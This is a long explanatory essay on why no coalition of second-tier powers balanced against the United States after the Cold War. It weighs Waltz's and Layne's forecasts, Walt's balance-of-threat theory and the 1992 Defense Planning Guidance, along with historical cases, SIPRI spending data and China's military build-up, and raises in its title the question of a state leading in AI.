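# Why no coalition balanced against American primacy after the Cold War, and whether the reasons would hold for a state leading in AI

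## What does it mean to balance against a dominant state?

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States became the only great power. Political scientists call this unipolarity, and they had little experience of it. For centuries, coalitions of neighbours had defeated European states that came close to dominating the continent, and the leading theory held that this was to be expected. Some of its proponents, including Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne, therefore forecast that other major powers would soon arm or ally against the United States. No such coalition formed, and scholars still disagree about why. The answer also bears on how other governments would respond to a state that pulled far ahead in artificial intelligence.

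Part of the disagreement is over what "balancing" means. Some writers use the word for what governments do and others for how power ends up distributed, so a claim can be true in one sense and false in the other.

### Anarchy, polarity and Waltz's theory

A state under attack can appeal to its friends or to the United Nations, but no higher authority can force either side to obey. Scholars call this absence of a government over governments anarchy, and it is compatible with a good deal of order. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024), an explainer for a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, sets out the usual reasoning about how states respond to this condition. States want to survive, but they cannot be certain what other states intend. No government can therefore safely rely on another's goodwill, and each has to find its own means of defence.

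Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system, where a great power is a state in the top military rank. Europe before 1914 was multipolar because it had several great powers, and the Cold War system was bipolar because it had two. A unipolar system has one, and the major states below it are called second-tier powers. After 1991, these were China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India.

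Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) sets aside leaders, ideologies and forms of government. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, summarise what remains as anarchy, which never changes, and polarity, which sometimes does. The system punishes some conduct and rewards other conduct, and governments learn from the results which policies are prudent. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes Waltz's short version of the argument: "In international politics, success leads to failure." When one state gathers far more power than the rest, the prudent policy for the others is to offset it, because a state that can dominate everyone may one day try, whatever its present rulers intend.

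European history makes the theory plausible. McCallion recounts how coalitions defeated the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany when they tried to dominate Europe. Some of these coalitions joined Catholics with Protestants or capitalists with communists, which suggests that fear of the strong outweighed a lot of mutual dislike. But these cases are all European. In the third century BC, the Chinese state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another, and no coalition stopped it.

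A more awkward difficulty is that the predictions of Waltz's theory are indeterminate. According to *Waltz theory of international politics*, a set of reading notes on his book, he conceded that the theory leads one to expect a loose condition of balance without making clear when that condition has failed to hold. Christensen and Snyder go further, arguing that Waltz wrote about properties of whole systems, such as the recurrence of balances, but his readers use him to predict what particular governments will do, and the same premises can sometimes imply opposite policies for the same government.

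### What a state can do about a stronger one

Hard balancing means offsetting a stronger state militarily, through arms or alliances. The Grand Alliance that fought Louis XIV is a standard example. The term does not cover milder resistance, such as using diplomacy or keeping one's options open.

Internal balancing means turning a state's own wealth, people and technology into military strength. The United States and the Soviet Union balanced against each other mostly in this way during the Cold War, because no third country was strong enough to shift the balance of power by joining either side. The Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, so the United States compensated with nuclear weapons and, later, with better technology in its conventional forces.

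External balancing means combining with other states. In 1894 the French republic and the Russian autocracy, which had little in common except their fear of Germany, formed an alliance. An alliance adds strength faster than a new army does and costs less, but its value depends on whether the partner will fight when needed.

A state can also bandwagon, which means aligning with the stronger or more threatening state instead of against it. Schweller thinks states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get something they want, so a state may join the winner even if no one has threatened it. He disagrees with theorists, who had tended to treat bandwagoning as surrender by a state too weak to resist. Mussolini fits Schweller's account rather well, since he declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had already all but defeated it.

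The frequency of bandwagoning matters a great deal for policy. If states usually balance, a great power can leave distant regions to look after themselves, and one that meddles everywhere will unite the states there against it. If they usually bandwagon, each small defeat makes another more likely. Schweller notes that scholars have mostly believed that states balance, while practitioners have mostly believed that they bandwagon. Dean Acheson warned the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell to the Soviet Union, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe would feel the effects.

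Finally, a government may see the danger but leave it to another state to confront. Christensen and Snyder call this buck-passing, and their example is Britain and France in the 1930s. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or exhaust each other in a war. Such waiting can let the aggressor eliminate its opponents one at a time.

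Before 1914, the same powers had bound themselves to their allies so tightly that one state's march to war dragged in the others. Christensen and Snyder explain the difference by what governments believed about attack and defense. Before 1914 they thought the attacker had the advantage, so an ally left alone might collapse within weeks. In the 1930s they thought the defender had it, so an ally could hold out and delay seemed to carry little risk. Both beliefs were mistaken. The argument concerns systems with several great powers, but the temptation to delay ought to be at least as strong under unipolarity, where no second-tier power can offset the leader by itself and each would prefer that another go first.

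### Walt's four components of threat

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, set out in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), holds that states balance against threats, of which power is only one part. Schweller expresses the threat a state poses as the product of four factors.

- Aggregate power: the state's total resources.
- Geographic proximity: how near it is, since military strength fades with distance. McCallion observes that NATO's eastern members fear Russia more than its western members do.
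- Offensive capability: how far its forces are suited to attacking others.
- Perceived intentions: how aggressive other governments believe it to be.

The last of these factors has no unit of measurement, so the multiplication is figurative. It means that if any one factor is close to zero, the threat may be small even when the others are large.

The change helps explain why the alliance against Germany in both world wars grew larger than it needed to be to win. That is hard to explain if states join the weaker side, but not if they join against the more dangerous one. The change also means that a state can balance energetically against a state that isn't the strongest in the system, so balancing against the strongest needs its own name, counterbalancing.

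Walt's critics mostly complained that he neglected domestic politics. Robert Kaufman argued that democracies balance late and badly, and that the theory failed in the 1930s, which should have been an easy case because Hitler was such a plain threat. Deborah Larson and Steven David pointed to fragile regimes that side with a threatening power because it can help them against enemies at home. Schweller had his own criticisms of Walt but thought he had the stronger arguments in these exchanges, because Hitler's aims were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939.

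That defence exposes a weakness in the theory, because it depends on what governments believed about Hitler at the time, and beliefs are hard to establish except from how governments acted. It is circular to infer from the lack of an alliance that nobody felt threatened, and then to explain the lack of an alliance by the lack of a threat. With independent evidence of what governments feared, balance-of-threat theory makes a different prediction from Waltz's for the case that arose in 1991. Waltz's reasoning implies that the concentration of power was enough to provoke a response, while Walt's implies that a very powerful state might provoke little response if it is far away and looks harmless.

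### Balancing as behaviour, balance as outcome

A state balances by arming or by forming alliances. Its aim is a balance of power, in which power is spread evenly enough that no state can dominate the others, but balancing can fail to produce one. Austria, Prussia, Britain and others combined against revolutionary France, whose armies defeated them in a major battle in 1794, and it took several more coalitions and some twenty years to defeat Napoleon. Britain and France balanced against Germany in 1939, but France fell the following summer. The Soviet Union armed against the United States for four decades, resulting in its own collapse and a larger American lead than before.

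Power can also become more even without any state trying to balance. *Preserving American Primacy* (Friedberg 2006), a study written under a Pentagon contract, separates four dangers to a leading state: a rising competitor, a hostile coalition, attacks by weak states or terrorists, and decay at home. Only the coalition is balancing by definition. A competitor may rise because its people want to be rich, and a leading state may decline because it ruins its own finances.

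The claim that nobody balanced against the United States could mean that no state tried, that some tried too weakly to matter, or that the gap in power did not close. Evidence that governments tried would come from their treaties, budgets and weapons, and from the reasons for them, because a missile bought because of a neighbour is poor evidence of balancing against Washington. Measuring the gap only requires comparing capabilities, whatever governments intended. Waltz's theory is mainly about outcomes that recur over long periods, so the absence of an alliance in any given year does not refute it. This makes the theory harder to refute but also less useful, because it includes no date by which the balance must return.

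### The American position in 1991 and the Defense Planning Guidance

Few people in Washington felt all-powerful as the Cold War ended. The historian Paul Kennedy had popularised the idea that the United States was overstretched, and a common saying was that Japan and Germany had won the Cold War. Christensen and Snyder wrote in 1990 that the world was arguably becoming multipolar again, and noted that Japan's national product had caught up with the Soviet Union's. The columnist Charles Krauthammer was in a minority when he announced a "unipolar moment" that year. Friedberg recalls that the first candidates for a future rival were a resurgent Russia, a reunified Germany and a fast-growing Japan.

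The military figures were different. *Choosing Primacy* (2018), an archival history of the first Bush administration's strategy, puts the American defence budget at the end of the 1980s at roughly $300 billion a year. For the Gulf War of 1991, the United States sent nearly 550,000 personnel and 1,990 aircraft, while its partners together sent 270,000 troops and 750 combat aircraft. The United States thus supplied about two-thirds of the people and almost three-quarters of the aircraft for a war on the far side of the world. Twenty-seven nations contributed forces. In this first war to show the new distribution of power, coalition partners also contributed $53.8 billion in money and kind towards an American bill of $61.1 billion.

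A country with a wide economic lead can still face a serious challenge. Friedberg estimates that Japan's economy was only about a seventh the size of America's on the eve of the Second World War, and that the Soviet Union's was probably less than a third the size at the start of the Cold War. American planners therefore had reason to think about new rivals even in a year of triumph.

They did so in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets out what the armed services should prepare for. The staff of Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, drafted it, and Zalmay Khalilzad led the work. The draft of 18 February 1992 circulated in the Pentagon with a covering memorandum, Vesser (1992), *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment*. A recipient leaked the draft, and on 8 March the *New York Times* printed long extracts, which MERIP's *One World,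 No Rivals* (1992) reproduces. The "first objective" was to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival" on the scale of the Soviet Union. To do this, the United States would keep any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory or Southwest Asia, regions whose resources could support a global power if one state controlled them.

The means the drafters proposed amount to a plan for heading off each kind of balancing. The United States would build an order that convinced potential competitors they could protect their legitimate interests without a larger role or a more aggressive posture. It would also take enough account of the advanced industrial nations' economic and political interests to discourage them from challenging its leadership. In Walt's terms, both measures lower the perceived threat. The drafters also planned to deter internal balancing. They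 wanted to keep competitors from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", partly by preserving the ability to rebuild American forces, so that no rival could hope to gain military predominance quickly or easily. To head off external balancing, a passage of the leak quoted in National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) called for preventing European-only security arrangements that would undermine NATO.

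*Choosing Primacy* credits the drafters with an early version of the scholarly argument that unipolarity need not provoke counterbalancing if the leader uses its power in ways that benefit others. The drafters expected to have to work at persuading other states, and they wanted overwhelming force in reserve in case persuasion failed.

The leak caused a row. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992), reported that the document rejected calls for the United States to share power. Senator Joseph Biden called it "a Pax Americana". Some analysts warned that its tone might push other states to buy the advanced weapons it was meant to discourage, which is balance-of-threat reasoning. According to PBS, the White House ordered Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, to have the draft rewritten. Lewis Libby, a senior Pentagon aide, oversaw the new version, which dropped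 the words about a "new rival".

It is doubtful whether much else changed. The National Security Archive cites the journalist James Mann, who judged that the new text kept most of the same ideas in softer words. *Choosing Primacy* goes further and treats the public version of January 1993 as the same strategy, since preventing hostile powers from dominating the key regions amounted to preventing a rival superpower. There is good evidence for this view, as Wolfowitz assured Cheney that the revision kept the substance he had liked in the February draft.

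Allied governments had noticed in any case. Bush's staff prepared him for a complaint from the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Observers had read the draft as a plan to hold back Germany, Japan and India as well as America's enemies. From March 1992, anyone in those three countries who followed the news knew that Pentagon planners hoped to keep their country from becoming a rival.

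## What did Waltz and Layne predict, and why?

Christopher Layne, an American political scientist, thought the leaked Pentagon draft described official policy accurately and that the policy would fail. In his article *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), he argued that American primacy would be short. Washington hoped to keep Japan and Germany content inside an American-led order, but Layne expected them to become great powers anyway. The "unipolar moment", he wrote, was "a geopolitical interlude that will give way to multipolarity between 2000-2010".

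Waltz published a similar forecast the same year, in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), and returned to it in 2000. Both men reasoned from Waltz's theory, known as neorealism or structural realism. They agreed on the direction of change and on most of the candidates, but only Layne gave dates.

### Growth, imitation and fear

Layne's argument is about "eligible" states, those with the resources to become great powers. In 1993 he was thinking mainly of Japan and Germany. Their governments could choose whether to seek that rank, but he thought they had little real choice, because a state that did not seek it would suffer. His warning example is nineteenth-century China, whose rulers ignored the competition around them. He considered Italy after 1860 far more typical, since it tried hard to become a great power even though it was poor and short of raw materials.

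Layne expected unipolarity to end partly because economies grow at different rates. If a leader's economy grows at 2 percent a year and a challenger's, half the size, grows at 5 percent, the challenger catches up in about 24 years, even though the leader keeps growing. Following the political scientist Robert Gilpin and the historian Paul Kennedy, he also argued that growth changes what a government wants. A richer state can challenge existing arrangements more easily, its ambitions rise, and it acquires markets, suppliers and bases abroad that it then has to defend.

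Layne also expected eligible states to copy the leader, a tendency he called the "sameness effect". Governments imitate the weapons, tactics and administrative methods that work for their rivals, because a government that doesn't will fall behind. A state with a great power's economy but not its weapons remains open to pressure from states that have both. Layne therefore predicted that Japan and Germany would acquire the full range of great-power capabilities, including nuclear weapons.

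Finally, he expected them to balance. Power under unipolarity is as unevenly spread as it can be among independent states, so the pressure to correct the imbalance should be "overwhelming". Walt's followers could object that states balance against threats, and that the United States might not look threatening. Layne answered that when one state is so far ahead, its power is itself the threat. A government that relies on the leading state's good intentions runs the risk that the state's next leaders won't share them.

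These mechanisms can operate separately. If China catches up with the United States because its workers and firms have become more productive, Layne was right about the outcome, but that outcome would not be evidence for his claim about fear.

None of the mechanisms implies a date, either. Layne probably based his dates in good part on Japan, whose national product he thought very likely to equal or overtake America's early in the following decade. He also saw signs that Japan and Germany were already becoming great powers. Japan was importing plutonium, had authorised unarmed soldiers to join United Nations peacekeeping, and had plans for a navy with aircraft carriers. Germany had led the European Community into recognising Croatia and Slovenia, and its defence minister wanted large transport aircraft. Its diplomats also insisted on speaking German at international conferences, though this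 is rather weak evidence of a bid for great-power status.

### France after 1660 and Britain after 1860

Layne tested his argument on two earlier periods when, he believed, one state had been as dominant as the United States was in 1993.

Around 1660, France had Europe's largest population and most efficient central administration. Spain was in decline, England had troubles at home, and Austria could not mobilise its resources as France could. Louis XIV's ministers built a standing professional army under central control and reformed the finances that paid for it. By 1713, England, Austria and Russia had joined France as great powers. England and Austria had organised the Grand Alliances against Louis and also copied French methods. During 25 years of almost continuous war with France after 1688, England built a sizeable standing army, the world's largest navy and a bureaucracy able to pay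 for them. Austria's reforms were less successful, and it was reacting to the Ottoman Empire as well as to France.

The timing fits Layne's argument poorly, because England waited 28 years to turn against France. In 1670 Charles II signed a secret treaty with Louis, and two years later England joined the French attack on the Dutch Republic. England changed sides only after Louis had spent two decades attacking his neighbours and William of Orange, his Dutch enemy, had taken the English throne. Balance-of-threat theory explains this at least as well as Layne's theory does. Layne concedes that power and threat are hard to separate in this case, but maintains that England was reacting at least as much to France's power as to the threat it posed.

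Britain is his other case. In 1860 the Royal Navy was as strong as the next three or four navies together, and Britain's industrial output per person was more than twice that of second-ranked France. Its rivals then grew faster. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.9 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, and the American share from 14.7 percent in 1880 to 32 percent in 1913. Germany built a battle fleet because its leaders feared that Britain could otherwise limit their independence. The United States began building modern battleships around 1890, and in 1895–96 it forced Britain to back down over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Japan's reformers had watched Britain defeat China in the Opium Wars, and they centralised and industrialised their country to avoid the same fate.

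One of Layne's figures looks wrong. He credits Britain with 53.2 percent of world manufacturing in 1860 but only 22.9 percent in 1880. Britain suffered no economic disaster in those twenty years, so the two numbers probably measure different things. Britain's lead in 1860 may therefore have been much smaller than America's in 1991.

The larger problem is that only Germany, of the three new powers, was responding directly to British dominance, as Layne himself says. He finds it unclear how far America's rise was a response to Britain, and he describes Japan's as an indirect one. Japan had no growth advantage either, since its share of world manufacturing rose only from 2.6 percent in 1860 to 3.8 percent in 1938. It became Britain's ally in 1902. France and Russia, long Britain's main rivals, had settled their quarrels with it by 1907, and London wanted them as counterweights to Germany. The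 coalition that fought in 1914 therefore included Britain and opposed Germany, its most dangerous challenger. Britain's strength was also mostly naval, and the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson have since found that European states balanced against land powers much more readily than against sea powers.

Even if both cases are sound, they do not support Layne's dates. He reports that neither period of sole leadership lasted more than fifty years. Fifty years from 1991 is 2041, yet he gave the United States only nine to nineteen years. His closing passage is more cautious, allowing up to fifty years for events to show whether the neorealists or their critics were right.

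### Waltz's expectations for Europe and Asia

In 1993 Waltz held that the world was still bipolar, though in an altered form, because Russia could take care of itself and no new great power had emerged. But Russia was too weak to hold the United States in check, and he expected other powers to do so, alone or together. The powers he named were Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China. He also expected the United States to remain the leading country, economically and militarily, for some years.

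By the time he wrote *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that the system was unipolar, but he thought unipolarity was the least durable configuration. He gave two reasons. The first is that dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad and so weaken themselves. The second, and the only one that leads to balancing, is that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future conduct even if it behaves with restraint. He compared this worry to the fear of unchecked power that led America's founders to divide power within their own government.

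Waltz doubted that American restraint would last. The Soviet threat had kept American policy steady during the Cold War, but he expected it to become capricious without a serious threat. He thought Washington acted in Bosnia because of domestic politics and to keep its leading position in Europe, not for its own security. Washington was also pushing Russia and China towards each other by extending NATO eastward and lecturing China on how to govern itself.

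Waltz was pessimistic about Europe. The European Union had the people, money, technology and forces of a great power, but it could act in foreign policy only with its members' consent, which ruled out anything bold. He expected it to have little influence unless Germany lost patience and led a coalition. He thought Russia might become a great power again, but further in the future.

The remaining candidates were China and Japan. Waltz thought China could keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, which would double its economy every eight to ten years. He did not think it needed as many nuclear weapons as the United States, because in his view two countries have nuclear parity once each has a secure second-strike force, meaning enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. He thought China either had such a force already or could easily build one. Japan had the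 world's second or third largest defence budget and could make the most advanced weapons, so he judged it closer than China to great-power rank, although China had more potential.

Waltz expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. He called a country that had a great power's economy but declined to become a great power "a structural anomaly", and thought the choice would be hard to sustain. Japan was close to nuclear-armed China and perhaps a nuclear-armed North Korea, it had reason to doubt the American guarantee, and its inhibitions would fade as the generation that remembered the war died. He cited a secret 1969 foreign ministry paper that recommended keeping the means to build nuclear weapons, and a prime minister who told parliament in 1994 that Japan was able to make them.

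More than a quarter of a century later, Japan still has no nuclear weapons. This may be because, as Waltz observed, staying months or moments away from a bomb protected Japan without unduly alarming its neighbours. If so, Japan had little to gain from building one as long as the American guarantee held. A Japanese bomb would also have been weak evidence for the wider forecast. Most of the dangers Waltz listed came from China, the two Koreas and Russia, so Japan would have been balancing against its neighbours rather than the United States.

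### Can a forecast without a date fail?

By 2000, nine years had passed without a new balance of power. Waltz argued that his theory could establish what would happen but not when, because it describes the pressures that the distribution of power puts on states, while governments decide how and when to respond. He attributed the delay to the number of great powers left after the Cold War. Earlier great wars had left several, so when the winning coalition broke up, its members could balance against one another. The Cold War left only one, so a new balance had to wait until other states became great powers. He thought the interval would look like "the blink of an eye" to later historians.

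The explanation is good, but it came late. Anyone could see in 1991 that no second great power was left, and a theorist could have concluded then that unipolarity would last a long time. The political scientist William Wohlforth did so in 1999, arguing that the American lead was too large for others to offset soon. According to Waltz, Wohlforth also believed that a balance would eventually return. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how soon it would return, which Waltz said his theory could not predict.

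A forecast with no date can't fail, but it becomes testable once someone gives it a yearly probability. If, for illustration, a new balance had a one-in-fifteen chance of forming each year, the chance of none forming in the fifteen years from 1991 to 2006 would be about 36 percent. If the yearly chance were one in fifty, which is closer to Layne's historical cases, it would be about 74 percent. The delay alone was therefore fairly weak evidence against the theory in 2006, though it counted against anyone who had expected a balance to form quickly.

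The theory is easier to test on what happens to states that don't compete. Layne wrote that eligible states which fail to become great powers are "predictably punished", and Waltz that states may ignore the imperatives of power but must expect to suffer for it. He had in mind invasion, dismemberment and loss of autonomy. Germany and Japan chose not to become great powers, and they were neither invaded nor dismembered. Layne could reply that they lost autonomy. In February 1992, for instance, Vice President Dan Quayle linked America's commitment to NATO to West European concessions in trade talks. But such pressure is far milder than what happened to nineteenth-century China.

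Waltz also defended his theory against scholars who had argued that states side with the strong more often than they balance. He called it a "numerical fallacy" to think that this would refute him. His theory predicts only a strong tendency of major states to balance "when they have to". He gave no independent way of telling when they have to, so a defender of the theory can always say that a state that did not balance did not need to. Waltz also counted each recurrence of balancing as impressive evidence for the theory, so he ought to have counted cases in which states did not balance as evidence against it.

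A more recent argument would shield the theory by definition. A Cato Institute reply to Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks argues that even weak balancing is evidence of how power is distributed, and that the pressures on Washington imply the system is not unipolar. If scholars adopted that rule, they could never observe balancing under unipolarity, because the first sign of it would lead them to reclassify the system.

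This leaves a general expectation that great-power competition will return. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, accepts that neorealists may have been right about this, but reports sceptics' complaint that the theory is too general and static to be much use. That seems fair to Waltz's version, but Layne's was more useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Layne's admission of error

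Layne had predicted that multipolarity would return by 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he wrote that his and Waltz's predictions of a quick return "were wrong" and gave three reasons.

- The neorealists had not fully appreciated that second-tier powers would feel pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it.
- They had not foreseen that virtually every possible counterbalancer (Russia, China, Germany and Japan) would have internal problems that limited what it could do. Here Layne cites Waltz's point that the Soviet collapse left nobody able to fill the gap.
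- They had not understood that it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

Layne saw part of the first problem in 1993, when he wrote that states might put up with American leadership as long as the benefits of free-riding on it outweighed the constraints. He expected this to prolong unipolarity only "somewhat". The appeal to internal problems weakens the theory more. Waltz left domestic affairs out of the theory, and if they decide whether four of the main candidates can respond, the distribution of power alone predicts much less than he and Layne claimed.

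The point about established leaders is the most serious objection because it undermines the historical argument. Many of Europe's famous coalitions stopped a state that was still trying to become dominant. Layne chose France in 1660 and Britain in 1860 because they were already dominant, and he concluded that such dominance provokes a fairly prompt response. If an established leader is harder to balance against, Layne should have expected a slow response from the start.

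Layne retracted the timing of his prediction but kept the reasoning. He wrote that the case for expecting unipolarity to produce new great powers was still correct, and that with China's rise the prediction might gradually be coming true. He also accused scholars who expected American primacy to last of confusing the absence of a new distribution of power with the absence of balancing. He suggested that observers had missed "leash-slipping", in which states build military strength so they can pursue an independent foreign policy. The distinction between balancing and its result is legitimate, but in 1993 Layne had predicted the result itself, a new distribution of power with Japan and Germany as great powers. Evidence that states were trying to balance does not make that forecast correct.

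### Do systems of states tend towards balance?

Both forecasts assumed that international systems tend to return to balance. The evidence for this came almost entirely from Europe since about 1500. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues studied eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than two thousand years. For each, they asked whether states had balanced and whether balance or domination had followed.

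Their findings were inconsistent with any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance. Qin's conquest of its rivals in China had parallels, since Assyria and Rome also came to dominate the systems around them. Existing versions of balance-of-power theory did not include the factors that best explained why some systems stayed balanced and others didn't.

A defender of Waltz can reasonably object that these empires became dominant by conquering their neighbours, whereas the United States became dominant when its rival collapsed. Germany, Japan and China survived as independent states that could grow and arm, unlike the states Qin conquered. Because of this difference, the study does not show that American primacy will last, but it does remove the presumption that primacy must be brief. Layne and Waltz relied on that presumption when they treated a new balance as the normal outcome and its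 absence as a delay.

Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, studied the great powers of the past two centuries. They found that these powers had typically avoided forming alliances against one another, but had consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances. On this evidence, the grand coalition that some observers expected against the United States after 1991 was unlikely, since great powers seldom form one even against equals. They were more likely to respond through their weapons programmes.

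The finding does not apply straightforwardly to unipolarity, because the other major states are by definition not great powers and may lack the means to compete. The two studies are still compatible, since states can arm and imitate all the time and fail to stop the strongest. But the evidence that great powers arm and imitate is better than the evidence that a balance results, which is awkward for Waltz because he claimed to explain outcomes and declined to predict what particular governments would do.

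## What did the other major powers do after 1991?

None of the second-tier powers formed an alliance against the United States, and most cut their forces in the first two decades after 1991. Germany, France and Britain stayed in NATO, Japan kept its defence treaty with Washington, and India joined no alliance. Russia and China are the possible exceptions, since both have armed heavily and moved closer together, but scholars disagree about whether this is the balancing that Waltz and Layne forecast.

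### Military spending and alliances

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the usual figures on military spending, both as a share of a country's output and in dollars. The share measures how much effort a government is making, while dollars adjusted for inflation measure how much more it is buying than before. If an economy doubles, its government can double its military budget without raising the share, so a rising share is better evidence that a government is responding to a threat.

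European states reduced their military effort. According to Carnegie Endowment (2015), NATO's 14 European members spent around $314 billion on defence in 1990, more than its 26 European members spent in 2015. France ended conscription in 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011, which would be unusual steps for states preparing to balance against a superpower. According to SIPRI (2026), Germany never spent more than 2 percent of its output on the military between 1990 and 2025. Japan spent 1.4 percent in 2025, its highest share since 1958, so it spent a smaller share throughout the years when Waltz and Layne expected it to become a great power. The United States also cut its spending after the Cold War, but more slowly than the other major powers, so its military lead grew.

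SIPRI has no figure for Soviet military spending in 1991, so Russia's starting point is hard to measure. But the Russian army was too weak to balance against anyone, since it lost a war against separatists in Chechnya, a small region of Russia, between 1994 and 1996. China's military spending has risen every year since 1995, the longest run of increases for any country in SIPRI's database.

The table gives SIPRI's figures for 2025 in current dollars and the change since 2016, adjusted for inflation. The Chinese and Russian figures are SIPRI's estimates.

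| State | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change, 2016–25 | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| India | 92.1 | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 89.0 | +32% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| France | 68.0 | +21% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
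| Japan | 62.2 | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The seven second-tier powers together spent $951 billion on their militaries in 2025, almost exactly as much as the United States alone. This comparison understates the usual gap, because American spending was unusually low that year. SIPRI counts military aid in the donor's budget, and Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025. European Pravda's *SIPRI ranks the world's top military spenders* (2026) reports that the United States has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

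Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons over time. Our World in Data's *Military spending*, which republishes the SIPRI series, warns that governments define military spending differently and that the dollar figures do not adjust for differences in the cost of living. Soldiers and shipyard workers earn less in China than in America, so China's $336 billion buys more there than the same sum in the United States.

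NATO had 16 members in 1991 and has 32 now, and no member has left. An interviewee in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2019) observed that most alliances disappear once the threat that produced them has gone, and that NATO is an exception. In 2009 France rejoined NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966. In 2015 Japan passed laws that let its forces help defend American ones in some circumstances. France and Germany joined Russia in opposing the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but none of the three offered to defend Iraq.

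### Lieber and Alexander's test for hard balancing

The quarrel over Iraq persuaded many observers that a backlash was beginning. Some analysts thought they already saw traditional hard balancing, and others thought that states were restraining the United States by milder means. *Waiting for Balancing* (Lieber and Alexander 2005) compared both claims with what the major powers were doing and found little credible evidence of either.

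Even scholars who argued that states were resisting American power accepted that there was little hard balancing, which makes the finding more believable. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, argued that states were resisting by milder means, so he had good reason to cite arms races and opposing alliances if he could find them. But he wrote that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had "mostly abandoned" hard balancing at the level of the international system.

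Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, proposed a stricter test, under which a policy counts as balancing only if the government would not have adopted it had the United States been less powerful. They listed four other motives to rule out first: economic interest, regional security, disputes over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They designed the test for milder resistance, but it also works for arms spending. For example, India spent 50 percent more on military aircraft in 2025 than it had originally budgeted, after a short war with Pakistan in May. It would presumably have done so however strong the United States was.

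Lieber and Alexander's explanation is weaker than their finding. They argued that American strategy then threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, while most other countries either shared America's interests in the war on terror or had no direct stake in it. This may be right for 2001 to 2005, but the major powers hadn't balanced in the 1990s either, before the war on terror began. Lieber and Alexander did make one good prediction, that only the states the United States was targeting were likely to balance. North Korea, which George W. Bush had placed in an "axis of evil", tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

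Some of the disagreement was about the definition of balancing. In *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters, Art, Brooks and colleagues (2005) debated whether to widen it to cover the policies that states were actually pursuing. A wider definition would count more policies as balancing, even if no government had changed its behavior.

### China's conventional build-up

China has done the most to make the 2005 findings look dated. In March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no good way to threaten them. It was already buying submarines, destroyers and fighters from Russia, and it later built better ones at home. Around 2010 it fielded a ballistic missile designed to hit ships at sea. It commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 2012 and its third in 2025. SIPRI reports that China tested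 prototypes of two new combat aircraft in 2025 and aims to finish modernising all its forces by 2035. China has also expanded its nuclear arsenal.

The timing of any acceleration in the build-up is less clear. China's military spending rose 7.4 percent in 2025, the largest rise in a decade, but it has stayed at about 1.7 percent of output since 2016. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, notes that the share had declined over a longer period before that. China's forces have therefore grown mainly because its economy has. If China spent the same share of output as the United States, its military budget would be about $610 billion instead of $336 billion. The Soviet Union spent more than a tenth of its output on its military throughout the Cold War.

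Even at this modest level of effort, China has gained on the United States. SIPRI's growth rates imply that the American military budget was roughly four times China's in 2016. It was 3.2 times China's in 2024 and 2.8 times in 2025, though part of the fall between those two years came from the absence of aid to Ukraine in the 2025 American figure.

China's military build-up appears to be aimed at least partly at the United States. AEI's *Our Prewar Era* quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying in 2023 that China was preparing "specifically for a war with the United States". Kendall had a budget to defend, so his word alone is weak evidence, but China's weapons support his claim. It has missiles built to hit aircraft carriers from a great distance, and since Taiwan has no carriers, they make most sense against the American navy. But Defense Priorities points out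 that much of China's spending goes to internal security and a substantial part to its borders and near abroad.

Brooks and Wohlforth's counterfactual helps separate two parts of China's military build-up. China would want Taiwan whatever the distribution of power, and would need ships and aircraft to take it. But it would have far less need for weapons that keep American carriers away if the United States could not intervene. Building those weapons seems to be hard balancing on any reasonable definition, and it began within a decade of the Soviet collapse. However, it is a response to what American forces can do near China's coast and would make sense even if a third great power existed elsewhere, so it is rather weak evidence that unipolarity itself provokes balancing.

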